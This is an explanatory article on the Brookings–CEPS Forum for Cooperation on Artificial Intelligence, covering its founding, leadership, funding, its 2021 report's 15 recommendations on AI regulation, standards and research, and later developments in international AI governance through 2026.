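# The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence: its founding, structure and leadership at Brookings and CEPS

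## How Brookings and CEPS founded the forum and how it is organised

The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a series of closed meetings about AI policy, run jointly by two think tanks, the nonprofit Brookings Institution in Washington and the independent Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. About four times a year, they bring experts from companies, civil society and universities together with officials of seven governments: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Australia and Singapore. According to Brookings, the forum aims to find openings for cooperation between countries on AI regulation, technical standards and research, and to turn ideas from the meetings into recommendations. The forum makes no rules, and its recommendations are not binding.

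### The founding, 2019 to 2020

The forum dates from the years when governments were moving from agreement on the ethics of AI to writing rules for it. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles with the approval of its members' ministers. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, a paper from early 2021, cites a comparison of 22 sets of AI principles from various bodies. Accountability, privacy or fairness appeared in about 80 percent of them, transparency in more than 70 percent, and human oversight in only a little over half.

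Washington and Brussels both supported the OECD principles, but by early 2020 they were taking rather different approaches to regulation. In January the White House proposed ten principles for regulating AI in the private sector, including an instruction to federal agencies to avoid regulation that needlessly held back innovation. On 19 February the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a white paper that pointed towards binding law. It proposed requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, probably with testing and certification, that would apply to every business offering AI products or services in the EU.

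Both institutes give 2019 as the forum's founding year, but its meetings started later. CEPS's *FCAI publishes progress report "Strengthening international cooperation on AI"* (2021) reports that CEPS and Brookings became partners in 2019 to explore transatlantic and international cooperation, and counts the forum's roundtables, as it called its early meetings, from June 2020. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2021) give the same two dates in *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, the forum's first big report. The institutes therefore probably agreed on the project in 2019, and the forum began work in June 2020. This is consistent with an article that Brookings published in early 2020, discussed below, which urged the US and the EU to develop a transatlantic dialogue on AI without mentioning that one existed.

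Canada, the EU, the UK and the US took part in the first roundtables, and Australia, Japan and Singapore had joined by October 2021. Kerry and colleagues describe the seven as leaders in AI policy and investment that share trade, security interests and democratic values, and put their share of world economic output at almost 50 percent. A year earlier, three of the same five authors had attributed around 50 percent to the US and the EU alone. Adding Japan, the UK and three more economies should have pushed the share well past half, so if both figures use the same measure, at least one is wrong.

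### The three founders

Qwoted's *International AI Summit 2023*, a conference listing, names the founders as Cameron Kerry and Joshua Meltzer of Brookings and Andrea Renda of CEPS.

Kerry is a lawyer who has worked in private practice on litigation and regulation. Under President Obama he was general counsel and acting secretary of the US Department of Commerce, and he took charge of the administration's privacy policy for consumers, which included a proposed privacy "bill of rights". He is a distinguished visiting fellow at Brookings.

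Meltzer was a trade negotiator in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade and then a diplomat at the Australian embassy in Washington before he joined Brookings, where he worked on digital trade. He was also an expert witness in Schrems II, a European case about data flows and privacy, according to Melbourne Law School's *Dr Joshua Meltzer*. By 2021 he also sat on Australia's National Data Advisory Council and on a committee for its AI Action Plan, so he was advising one of the forum's governments while he helped to lead the forum. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, also call him a founder but describe his time at Brookings as over. Elham Tabassi now leads the forum with Kerry and Renda.

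Renda heads the CEPS unit that studies global governance, regulation, innovation and the digital economy. According to AIworld.eu's *Andrea Renda*, he has been research director of CEPS as a whole since November 2023. Before that, he was a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission asked to draft guidelines for trustworthy AI. The 2020 white paper adopted the group's seven requirements. Renda had therefore taken part in the process that produced the European approach before the American founders began comparing it with the White House's.

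The three men specialise in privacy law, trade and regulation, which largely explains the forum's initial concern that different national rules would stop data, products and research from crossing borders.

### The case for a transatlantic dialogue

Brookings' *The U.S. and EU should base AI regulations on shared democratic values* came out about a week after the white paper and contains most of the founding argument. It compared the White House principles with the seven European requirements, which include human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability, and found a good deal of overlap. Both sides wanted public trust in AI and worried about discrimination, privacy and security. The article concluded that the US and the EU agreed on the need for regulation, and that the hard part was regulating without creating needless barriers to trade and investment.

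This was a generous reading of the American text, since instructing agencies to hold back is hardly agreeing that new rules are needed. The article also included a warning that the white paper was likely to raise eyebrows in the US. But its practical proposal, a dialogue among governments and stakeholders to align AI regulation, did not depend on the two sides already being close. The aim was to set standards that the rest of the world would adopt in practice. The forum is more or less that dialogue, with a wider membership.

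A longer version followed in June 2020, the month of the first roundtable, when Meltzer, Kerry and Alex Engler addressed the Commission directly in *Submission to the EC White Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Engler was a Brookings fellow with a decade of experience as a data scientist at policy institutes. Renda did not sign the submission, and it does not mention the forum, so it is evidence of the American side's views, not of a joint programme.

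The US and the EU had backed an open internet together, and Meltzer and colleagues feared that without a similar effort on AI the two would lose ground to China, which was using AI to monitor and detain ethnic minorities. They cited Freedom House, a US democracy group, which had counted 18 countries that had bought Chinese AI surveillance tools. They argued that whoever leads in AI gains outsized economic benefits, which bring the influence to shape global rules, and that a joint market of about 770 million people could offset China's advantage in data. They also pointed to joint work in which AI would soon matter, such as NATO, climate technology and trade negotiations.

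They then proposed work in three areas.

**Innovation.** The submission's boldest idea was a "CERN approach to AI". CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which also has members from outside Europe. An AI equivalent would draw contributions from governments and companies, and would pool hardware, software and data for the most demanding research problems. The Commission already wanted a "lighthouse" centre for AI research in Europe, and the submission suggested linking it to American research from the start. The smaller proposals were more joint research grants, easier travel for researchers, and common protocols for linking public data sets.

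On regulation, the submission proposes that the two sides first move from general principles to particular uses of AI and compare their concerns about each. Next they should develop a common method for assessing risk that compares an AI system with whatever it replaces. For example, bias in an automated decision should be compared with the bias of the people who would otherwise decide. Because AI systems and their uses change, regulators should review their rules regularly and learn from supervised trials ("sandboxes"). The choice of remedy comes only after these steps, and might be new law, existing law, official guidance, voluntary standards or voluntary labels. New law should target high-risk categories and pass a cost-benefit test.

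A technical standard sets out how to build, test or describe a product. Meltzer and colleagues wanted the US and the EU to favour international standards, such as those from the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. Where each side wrote its own standards, they wanted the two to recognise each other's conformity assessments, so that a product tested on one side would not need a second test on the other. They also treated data policy as a matter of standards, and there they made their sharpest criticism of the Commission. They wrote that the white paper's repeated talk of European "technological sovereignty" should not lead to data standards that prevent interoperability with the US.

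The argument about the cost of divergence is sound. A developer who has to build and certify a system twice pays twice, so both sides might want to avoid that even if they didn't share democratic values. The case relies too heavily on the appeal to shared values. The US and the EU had those values in common in 2020 and still regulated personal data very differently. The EU had a general privacy law, while the US had no federal one. Shared values don't determine how much risk two legislatures will accept, or whether they will prefer a law to guidance.

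The test against the status quo can also only weaken the case for regulation. If an AI system does some harm but less than the alternative, under the submission, regulators would reconsider whether to regulate it at all. That is reasonable for a scheduling tool but harder to apply to a new kind of system with no human predecessor. Meltzer and colleagues used a 2018 McKinsey survey of about 400 uses of AI to suggest that such cases were the minority. In the survey, 16 percent of uses were entirely new, while 69 percent improved on existing analytical techniques. Their account of risk also belongs to that period, covering bias, privacy, product safety and misuse by authoritarian states, but not AI systems that escape human control.

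### How a dialogue works

Brookings says the forum is housed in its Center for Technology Innovation and its Global Economy and Development programme. Renda and his unit handle the work at CEPS. The permanent staff seems to be small. In the 2021 report, Kerry and colleagues thanked three people at Brookings and one at CEPS for help with research and project management. One of them, Aaron Tielemans, went on to oversee the forum's operations and research projects, according to Encompass' undated profile, *Aaron Tielemans*.

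Melbourne Law School describes the forum as a "track 1.5" dialogue. In diplomacy, track 1 means official talks between governments, and track 2 means talks among private experts. Track 1.5 brings serving officials and outside experts together to talk without negotiating. The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may report what they heard but not who said it. Officials can therefore try out ideas their governments have not approved, and company experts can admit to problems without being publicly named.

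*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes one meeting from start to finish. Before the dialogue of 23 July 2026, the organisers sent participants a briefing guide. It covered each of that summer's international AI meetings, from the G7 summit in France to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and then recent American policy. It ended with five discussion questions and a reading list. Two panels followed. Afterwards, the forum's leaders and staff wrote a summary and published it with the guide.

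The summary attributes remarks to "one speaker" or "several participants" throughout, which protects the speakers but limits what outsiders can learn. For instance, Tanner and colleagues report that participants generally agreed on the need for independent evaluation of AI beyond the government-backed AI safety institutes. This would be newsworthy if officials from seven governments held that view, but not if most of the people who spoke were academics. The summary does not say who attended or give any other way to tell.

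For the 2021 report, the five authors supplemented the forum's meetings with individual interviews of participants and their own research. The forum's work also includes public events. Kerry, Meltzer and Renda curated the International AI Summit of 2023, and Forum Europe's *Reflect on the International AI Summit 2025* (2025) credits the forum as co-curator of the Brussels edition in December 2025.

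The forum's reports are published under the names of researchers, not governments. Brookings attaches a notice that the conclusions are solely those of the authors, and CEPS adds that they should not be attributed to CEPS or the European Union. The 15 recommendations in the 2021 report, for example, are conclusions that five researchers reached after listening to officials, not an agreement among those officials.

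### Donors and independence

Brookings and CEPS give no budget for the forum in their descriptions of it, but in the forum's reports they disclose who funds each institute as a whole.

| Report | Donors to Brookings | Donors to CEPS |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021, Kerry and colleagues | Amazon, Apple, Deloitte, Facebook, Google, IBM, MasterCard, McKinsey, Microsoft, Salesforce, the US State Department, the National Science Foundation, the University of Pennsylvania, the World Bank | Facebook, Google, Microsoft |
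| February 2026, Tanner and colleagues | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company | Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft |

Google, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook) gave to both institutes in both years. The lists show no amounts. Two of the 2021 donors, the State Department and the National Science Foundation, are agencies of the US government, which takes part in the forum.

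In their August 2026 briefing, Tanner and colleagues call Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft "general, unrestricted donors" to Brookings, meaning that the companies did not tie the money to a project. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, has also given money for work on particular subjects. In September 2023, *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI* (Gosselink, 2023) announced a $20 million fund for think tanks and universities and listed Brookings among the first recipients. The fund was to explore, among other questions, which governance structures best promote responsible AI innovation, which is very close to the forum's own subject. Two months later, *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe* (Walker, 2023) named CEPS among the first recipients of a €5 million European fund under the same project. Neither announcement mentions the forum. CEPS's *European Ecosystem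 of Excellence in AI* lists the Google Foundation, apparently as funder, for a separate project on Europe's AI industry and the skills it needs, with Renda on the team.

The grants listed on the MacArthur Foundation's *Brookings Institution* page include $500,000 in both 2023 and 2025 for the Center for Technology Innovation, one of the forum's two homes at Brookings, and $2 million in 2025 for a wider Brookings initiative on AI and emerging technology. None of the grant descriptions mentions the forum. The clearest case of outside funding for one person's part in the work is a modest one. The Fulbright-Schuman programme, a transatlantic exchange scheme, paid for Rosanna Fanni, the CEPS researcher who co-wrote the 2021 report, to stay at Brookings in 2020 and 2021. The forum is most likely funded by the two institutes' general funds and by grants to the units that house it. In that case,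 company money would be part of its support without any company having sponsored it.

Both institutes deny that this affects their work. The 2021 and 2026 reports include nearly the same sentence, that their findings "are not influenced by any donation", alongside a commitment to quality, independence and impact. Such a statement can rule out a donor editing a draft, but it does less to address the more common worry about company-funded policy research, that researchers who depend on a donor's goodwill may avoid some topics and soften some conclusions without being asked.

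The positions in the 2020 submission suit large American technology companies, which gain from rules that match across borders, from voluntary standards where these can replace law, and from a Europe that does not pursue technological sovereignty too far. But the same positions follow quite naturally from careers in trade and privacy law, and Meltzer and colleagues accepted that some uses of AI needed new regulation. The agreement between the donors' interests and the authors' views does not show whether either group influenced the other. Attendance lists and the size of each donation would help settle this, but the forum's reports give neither. One of the five questions for the July 2026 dialogue was what role "private-sector tech giants" should play in shaping governments' economic security frameworks, and the donor notice at the foot of the same page names four of these companies.

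## The first roundtables and the 2021 report, 2020 to 2021

Brookings and CEPS publications differ on how many roundtables the forum held between June 2020 and its first full report in October 2021. In the report's preface, Kerry and colleagues count eight in 12 months. CEPS counted nine in 16 months when it announced the report that October. Brookings' *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies*, an introduction to the report published after its launch, also counts nine, but in 18 months. The counts are broadly consistent, because Kerry and colleagues drew on the first eight roundtables and a ninth took place before publication. Brookings probably measured its 18 months from early 2020, the date its article gives for the forum's founding.

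Outsiders can learn what participants discussed only from scattered remarks in the report. At least one roundtable covered how to define AI, and two covered its risks. The talks on standards focused on ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. One participant complained that people at international meetings talked a lot about cooperation but gave few examples of it.

Kerry and colleagues describe the forum in fairly modest terms, as an attempt to reduce many policymakers' uncertainty about what other governments wanted from AI policy. They place it at the lightest end of an OECD scale of methods for regulatory cooperation, which runs from exchanging information to handing rules over to a supranational body.

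### A paper for the Biden administration

In February 2021, Meltzer and Kerry addressed a Brookings paper to the new Biden administration. They saw challenges to American leadership in AI from China and from governments whose "prescriptive regulation" might stifle innovation and discriminate against American technology firms. The EU, then drafting its AI law, was an obvious candidate for the latter group, but they also called it pivotal to any cooperation. They wanted the United States and the EU to move quickly, before AI became as lasting a source of friction as privacy.

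They set the administration three goals: to develop AI cooperatively for the world's benefit, to align with the EU, and to respond to China. They also suggested an annual leaders' meeting on technology that would include Chile and possibly Taiwan, South Korea and India. Their most original idea was for governments to pick a large problem in health or climate, use AI to work on it together, and sort out their differences over ethics and regulation along the way instead of trying to settle them in the abstract.

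This paper mentions the forum in one sentence, which lists Australia, Japan and Singapore among the participating governments, so all three had probably joined by February 2021. The list omits the UK, presumably by mistake, since the UK had taken part from the start.

### The case for cooperation in the October report

Kerry and colleagues give seven reasons for cooperation, most of them economic. AI research needs so much data, computing power and talent that it helps to pool them. The extra cost of divergent rules, also a theme of the 2020 submission, falls hardest on small firms. Common rules would let specialised companies sell parts of a larger system, so that one product might combine a language model from Canada, video analysis from Japan and network analysis from France. The other reasons concern trust in AI, global problems such as pandemics, and the defence of democratic principles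 against authoritarian uses of AI.

Kerry and colleagues illustrate the cost of divergence with a 2018 OECD estimate that differing regulations cost the financial industry about $780 billion a year, or 5 to 10 percent of turnover. The figure is more of a warning than an estimate for AI, because finance is heavily regulated and hardly any government had an AI-specific law in 2021. Their evidence on research is more direct. International teams wrote 27.8 percent of AI papers in 2019, so restrictions on data or travel would disrupt work already under way.

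They did not ask for complete harmonisation, which they thought unlikely because the seven governments differ in legal tradition, economic structure and the weight they give to particular rights. They also thought it unnecessary, since countries can learn from each other's different approaches and compete to find the best ones. They argued that governments should act soon, because AI policy was still young everywhere and would be easier to align before they had passed their laws.

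This is a good argument, but following it would have required more of some of the seven than of others. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the first attempt at a comprehensive law on AI, and none of the other six had anything comparable. In practice, early alignment meant either that the EU would adjust its draft or the others would move towards it.

### The 15 recommendations

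| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Regulation | R1: consider international cooperation when drafting national policy. R2: refine a common approach to responsible AI. R3: agree on a definition of AI. R4: agree on the outlines of a risk-based approach. R5: set "redlines". R6: cooperate within sectors such as health and finance. R7: build a joint platform for regulatory experiments. R8: exchange experience of AI in government. R9: cooperate on accountability, including audits. |
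| Data | R10: assess how AI affects international data governance. |
| Standards | R11: develop standards step by step. R12: encourage Chinese participation on industry-led terms. R13: expand trade rules for AI standards. R14: fund wider participation in standards bodies. |
| Joint research | R15: agree on criteria and governance for large international projects. |

**A common definition (R3).** Each of the seven governments had its own official definition of AI. Canada's definition covered technology for tasks that would ordinarily need "biological brainpower". Japan's guidelines on AI contracts defined AI technology as machine learning, in which software learns from data, or related software. An American defence statute listed five alternative definitions. The EU's draft AI Act covered software built with any technique on an attached list.

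Kerry and colleagues wanted one broad definition of AI that does not depend on how the software works. They modeled it on the definition from an OECD expert group, which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment. A narrower definition could target the techniques that worry regulators most, but it would quickly become outdated and developers could evade it by mixing techniques.

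A broad definition might also lead the law to regulate systems that few people would call AI. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’*, a comparison of EU and US strategies, that the EU's list included "statistical approaches".

**A shared approach to risk (R4).** Most FCAI governments had already endorsed a risk-based approach, in which the demands on an AI system rise with the harm it could do, but they assessed risk differently. The draft AI Act sorted systems into four levels of risk to safety and fundamental rights, with bans at the top level and detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Under American guidance, agencies were to compare expected harms with expected benefits, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing a voluntary framework for managing risk. A system could therefore count as high-risk in the EU but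 be acceptable in the US because its benefits were large.

Under R4, governments would work out which risks to consider, whether to sort systems into classes, and what kind of assessment each class needs. Kerry and colleagues expected general agreement fairly soon but thought a common classification would take longer. They suggested a register that would show how each country rated the same application in the meantime, so that governments could at least see where they differed. Agreement may remain partial, as it has for medical devices, which governments have regulated for much longer. The US sorts devices into three risk classes, and Japan and the EU each use four.

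Their list of risks was broader than the one in the June 2020 submission and included the collapse of critical infrastructure, damage to the democratic process, and accidents caused by algorithms interacting with each other. They also thought researchers had paid too little attention to AI's safety and security risks.

**Redlines (R5).** A redline is a use of AI that governments agree to prohibit. The draft AI Act already proposed banning several uses, including social scoring by governments (rating people on their behaviour) and some remote biometric identification in public places. Kerry and colleagues suggested starting with a short list, giving generalised social scoring as their example, and adding to it as agreement grew.

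Social scoring was an easy place to start because they associated it with China and not with any of the seven. Facial recognition would have been harder. San Francisco had banned government use and Portland had banned private use, but Roberts and colleagues note that White House officials had criticised states that considered bans.

**A platform for sandboxes (R7).** Kerry and colleagues proposed a shared repository where governments would record their sandboxes (supervised trials of AI products) and the lessons from them. They considered this feasible in the short term, even if governments agreed on nothing else. Later, governments might align their criteria so that a developer could complete a sandbox in one country and use the result in others.

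The second stage is harder because sandboxes differ in purpose. An American consumer finance regulator had offered companies up to two years' relief from certain rules. The EU's draft encouraged strictly supervised sandboxes, and only for products not yet in use. A company that did well while exempt from a rule would not have shown that it could comply with that rule.

### What would change for one company

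Suppose a small Canadian company sells hospitals a program that uses a statistical formula to flag patients who are likely to get worse. It wants to enter the EU, US and Japanese markets. Under the 2021 definitions, the program might count as AI in the EU, whose draft covered statistical methods, but not under Japan's guidelines, which emphasized machine learning. Under R3, the program would have the same status everywhere. With a broad definition, it would probably count as AI, so the company might have to follow AI rules in places where it had faced none.

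R4 would mostly affect the paperwork. If the governments agreed on which risks to examine and how, the company could write one assessment, covering risks such as missed cases and worse results for some groups of patients, and reuse most of it in each market. Each regulator could still reach a different decision and impose different duties. R7 would let the company begin with a supervised trial in, say, the UK, and regulators elsewhere could look up the results. If the governments had also aligned their criteria, the company might not need to repeat the trial.

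The company would still need separate approvals, because none of these recommendations requires one government to accept another's decision. The savings would be limited, and largest for a company with few lawyers. The company would also still have to find out whether privacy law allows it to send European patient records to the US to improve its formula.

### Data, standards and a joint project

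Kerry and colleagues criticised both the US and the EU on data. They argued that the lack of a general American privacy law weakened Washington's case for the free flow of data, and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, hindered research. They cited an April 2021 report in which three networks of European academies found no workable way to share health data with public researchers outside Europe. In 2020 the EU's highest court had also struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that companies used to transfer personal data to the US.

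R10 is a mild response to these problems. It calls for a study of how data rules affect AI research and for more work on techniques that analyse data without exposing personal information. The restraint is understandable, since the US and the EU were already negotiating a replacement for Privacy Shield in separate talks.

The proposals on standards are more ambitious. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, members should base their technical regulations on international standards unless those standards are ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement applies only to goods, while much AI reaches customers as a service. R13 would extend the obligation to services, first through trade agreements between two or a few countries and later in the WTO. If it worked, international AI standards would gain legal weight.

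R12 concerns China's part in writing those standards, which alarmed Western security officials but worried industry members of the committees less. Kerry and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence, which suggested that China had not managed to push through standards designed to favour it. The rule of one vote per country in ISO and IEC, and the emphasis on technical expertise, had limited Chinese influence. Kerry and colleagues therefore wanted FCAI governments to encourage Chinese participation, but also to agree on trade and other measures to penalise anyone who used the standards bodies strategically to delay or block work.

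They did not explain how governments would tell strategic delay from an ordinary technical objection, which also slows a standard down. They also warned that rivalry between states could damage bodies that depend on technical judgement. Trade penalties for behaviour in a committee would risk bringing that rivalry into those bodies.

R15 developed the February paper's idea of cooperating by doing something together. Kerry and colleagues set six criteria for a joint research project:

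- It addresses an important problem that crosses borders.
- It needs resources on a scale that makes pooling worthwhile.
- Its results are a public good, available to poorer countries as well.
- It serves as a test bed where the partners have to settle questions of regulation, ethics and risk.
- The partners can measure its progress and wider effects.
- Governments start it, but companies, universities and civil society share in running it.

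Kerry and colleagues took CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station as models, and one candidate project was the use of AI in earth observation to study climate change. They admitted that such projects had flourished in the friendlier 1990s, and that Russia had just announced that it would leave the space station. A climate project could also succeed without resolving the hardest disagreements about AI regulation, because satellite images of forests and ice contain little personal data and nobody uses them to decide who gets a job or a loan.

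### A club of democracies

Kerry and colleagues called the seven governments "natural partners". The governments had ties in trade and security. All seven belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative launched in 2020, and all except Singapore belonged to the OECD. According to the report, their common values could guide AI governance that was open and accountable to citizens.

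Some of the report's evidence suggests that the values left plenty of room for disagreement. It reproduces a comparison by BSA, a software industry group, of AI principles from four of the seven. All four sets covered fairness and explainability, but Singapore's omitted privacy and security, and Japan's omitted a risk-based approach. Japan also considered binding rules for AI across all sectors unnecessary for the time being, while the EU was drafting such rules.

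Earlier in 2021, Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, had doubted that even Europe and the US wanted the same thing. In *Artificial divide*, Franke argues that Washington wanted help against China, while Europeans were more concerned with ethics and saw the US as their main competitor. France warned in its AI strategy against becoming a digital colony of Chinese and American giants, and Denmark said in its own that Europe should copy neither China nor the US. Many EU policymakers also hoped that "trustworthy AI" would become a European selling point, which Franke points out gave them a reason not to share it. Franke preferred to start with non-combat military AI, such as logistics and maintenance, because NATO already provided a setting. Kerry and colleagues had excluded national security from their work.

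Roberts and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two weeks after the report came out. They found that the EU put individual citizens first, while the US prioritized national competitiveness. Both supported the OECD principles, but this did not mean they agreed on what trustworthy AI should look like. The EU's pursuit of digital sovereignty also conflicted directly with the US interest in open markets for American technology companies. The researchers concluded that expectations of deep transatlantic cooperation "should be tempered", although worsening relations with China might bring the two sides closer.

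Like the 2020 submission, the report relied too heavily on shared values. The objections weaken the recommendations less, because many of them need only a common interest in lower costs. A register of sandbox trials, for example, would be useful even to governments that disagreed about almost everything else. Kerry and colleagues had also conceded that national interests and different understandings of the same values would limit convergence. But if the seven governments differed this much, shared values are a weak reason to exclude others.

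Neither China nor any poorer country took part. Kerry and colleagues mention the UN Secretary-General's complaint that global discussions of AI lacked inclusiveness and that few initiatives were open to countries outside the established groups. In response, they proposed that richer governments fund wider participation in standards bodies and hold more meetings in less developed countries (R14), and that those countries get access to the results of joint research (R15). Less developed countries could then comment on technical standards and use the research, but seven governments that had already agreed among themselves would set the definition of AI, the risk categories and the redlines.

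One practical reason to start small is that seven governments can agree more quickly than 190. The OECD principles are a precedent for wider adoption, since the G20, which includes China and Russia, later based its own AI principles on them. But those principles are not binding, and a government has much less reason to object to a general statement about fairness than to rules that other countries wrote for its exports.

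In the report, Kerry and colleagues recommended that democracies cooperate selectively with China and prepare for a split in the digital world. They shared the 2020 submission's objections to Chinese surveillance and wanted FCAI governments to coordinate export controls and investment screening to keep some AI technology from undemocratic states. But they also regarded Chinese scientists as valuable research partners and considered China necessary for solving global problems. They thought democracies should accept Chinese progress in some areas, limit threats where they could, and try to influence the rest. If the digital world divided anyway, democracies should make sure the systems they relied on were trustworthy.

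This was more open than the China policy that many in Washington favoured, but it left the main question for future roundtables. Kerry and colleagues proposed seven topics for them, including how far cooperation with China was possible and what its drawbacks would be. The forum would discuss this without Chinese officials taking part.

### The launch

The forum launched the report on 27 October 2021 at an online symposium of the Brookings Global Forum on Democracy and Technology. Brookings billed the event as a discussion of how democracies could govern technology while "outcompeting authoritarian models". Nadine Dorries, the UK's Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, gave the keynote, according to Brookings' transcript, *Aligning Technology Governance with Democratic Values* (2021). Kerry, Meltzer and Renda then discussed the report with officials from Australia, Canada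 and the US, and with representatives of Twitter and IBM, a Brookings donor.

Dorries called the report "excellent" and a "helpful step" towards international collaboration on AI, according to Brookings. She had good reason to welcome work on the subject, since the UK held the G7 presidency and was preparing its own technology forum for November. The remarks Brookings quotes do not commit the UK to any of the report's 15 recommendations.

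## Wider topics and the case for distributed governance, 2022 to early 2025

The forum began its follow-up of the 15 recommendations with the one on joint research (R15). In the 2021 report, Kerry and colleagues had promised that the forum would try to develop a concrete roadmap for large international projects, which governments could then adopt.

### Joint research and privacy technologies

On 10 February 2022 the forum held a roundtable on four possible subjects for a joint project: climate change, public health, better measurement of the economy, and privacy-enhancing technologies. The Brookings working paper that followed later that year, *AI cooperation on the ground*, recommended two of them: using AI to monitor and manage climate change, and speeding up the development and adoption of privacy-enhancing technologies.

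These technologies let people learn from data without seeing the personal information in it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy, lists several. In federated learning, each hospital or bank trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator, who combines them. Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted.

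The choice suited the forum because these methods offered a way around the dispute over data transfers. With federated learning, a European and an American hospital could train a model together without moving patient records. Some legal doubt would remain, since a trained model can leak details of its training data.

On 8 December 2021, six weeks after the forum launched its report, the UK government (2021) announced that the UK and the US would run prize challenges for privacy-enhancing technologies. Entrants had to use federated learning to detect financial crime or to forecast a person's risk of infection in a pandemic. The first phase drew 76 entries, and 12 won a total of $157,000, according to the NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*. NIST puts the whole prize pool at $1.6 million. The two governments presented the final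 winners in March 2023.

The governments announced the challenges before the roundtable met, so the 2022 paper cannot have prompted them. The 2021 report called for more research on such technologies (R10), but it came out only six weeks before the announcement, which is very little time for two governments to design a joint programme involving several agencies. It seems more likely that the challenges helped put the subject on the roundtable's list.

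The prize challenges did match part of R15. Entrants could consult financial and privacy regulators, according to the White House's *U.S. and UK Governments Collaborate on Prize Challenges to Accelerate Development* (2022), so the project tested rules as well as software. But the $1.6 million contest involved only two of the seven governments and was far smaller than CERN and the International Space Station, which Kerry and colleagues had named as models.

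### From draft laws to safety institutes

By Dialogue 15, in October 2022, two of the seven governments had drafted binding AI laws. Participants discussed Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the EU AI Act's conformity assessment, which is the procedure for checking that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. They also discussed the American AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles.

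Dialogue 16 took place on 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Topics included general-purpose AI and the chain of companies between a model's developer and its final users. Participants also reviewed progress on the 2021 recommendations, but Brookings' published summary does not include their conclusions.

The forum devoted a meeting in May 2023 (Dialogue 18) to generative AI, where participants asked whether new laws should be technology-neutral or specific to AI. The risk-based approach of 2021 was harder to apply to generative AI. A regulator can rate the risk of a program that flags sick patients because it has one use, but a general-purpose model has thousands, most of them chosen by its customers.

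The forum also began to look beyond rich democracies. In March 2023, participants discussing plans for the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, kept returning to the problem of including poorer countries. Dialogue 21, in February 2024, covered the national AI strategies of Nigeria, Senegal, Egypt, Rwanda, Kenya and Tanzania, along with the African Union's. Dialogue 25, in February 2025, covered those of Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. The forum still brought together officials of the same seven governments, but they were now discussing how to give others a larger part in their AI policy.

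Safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, came up at two dialogues in 2024. The UK had set up the first around the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and several other FCAI governments followed. The second dialogue, Dialogue 24, prepared for the institutes' first network meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024, so the date Brookings gives for the dialogue, 15 November 2025, must be an error for 2024.

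### Three recommendations and what governments did

**The common definition (R3)** did best. In late 2023 the OECD's members approved a revised definition of an AI system. The OECD says it dropped the requirement that people define a system's objectives because a system can also acquire implicit objectives in training. It also added "content" to the list of outputs, to cover generative AI, and made it central to the definition that an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce an output.

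The final AI Act uses nearly the same terms. In Recital 12, EU lawmakers wrote that the definition of AI should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations" and should exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The Canadian company's formula for spotting at-risk patients might therefore count as AI if a computer had derived it from patient data, but not if doctors had written it.

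This is roughly what the forum had wanted, but there is little evidence that the forum helped bring it about. The OECD's stated reasons were technical accuracy and alignment with the EU and Japan, and its explanation does not mention the forum. Kerry and colleagues had also backed a definition that was already likely to prevail. In 2021 they modelled it on the work of an OECD expert group and described convergence as "already partly underway".

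**Redlines (R5).** The AI Act prohibits eight practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in some settings, and indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The bans have applied since February 2025. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A year later, no authority had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

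The forum can claim little credit for the EU's list of prohibited AI practices. Social scoring, the forum's own example of a redline, was already one of the four practices in the Commission's original proposal, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). R5 also called for a list that all seven governments would accept, but only the EU has adopted this one. In June 2026 the EU extended it to AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This is the gradual expansion Kerry and colleagues had imagined, except that only one government carried it out.

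The risk-based approach (R4) seemed to be making progress for a while. NIST published its voluntary risk framework in January 2023 and the EU passed its law in 2024, although their risk categories still differed.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and told officials to undo measures taken under it that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Canada's bill lapsed the same month, when its Parliament was prorogued. In June 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products, as its diplomatic service reported in *Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that the change left the Act's risk-based structure alone. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards that companies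 needed to show compliance were not ready.

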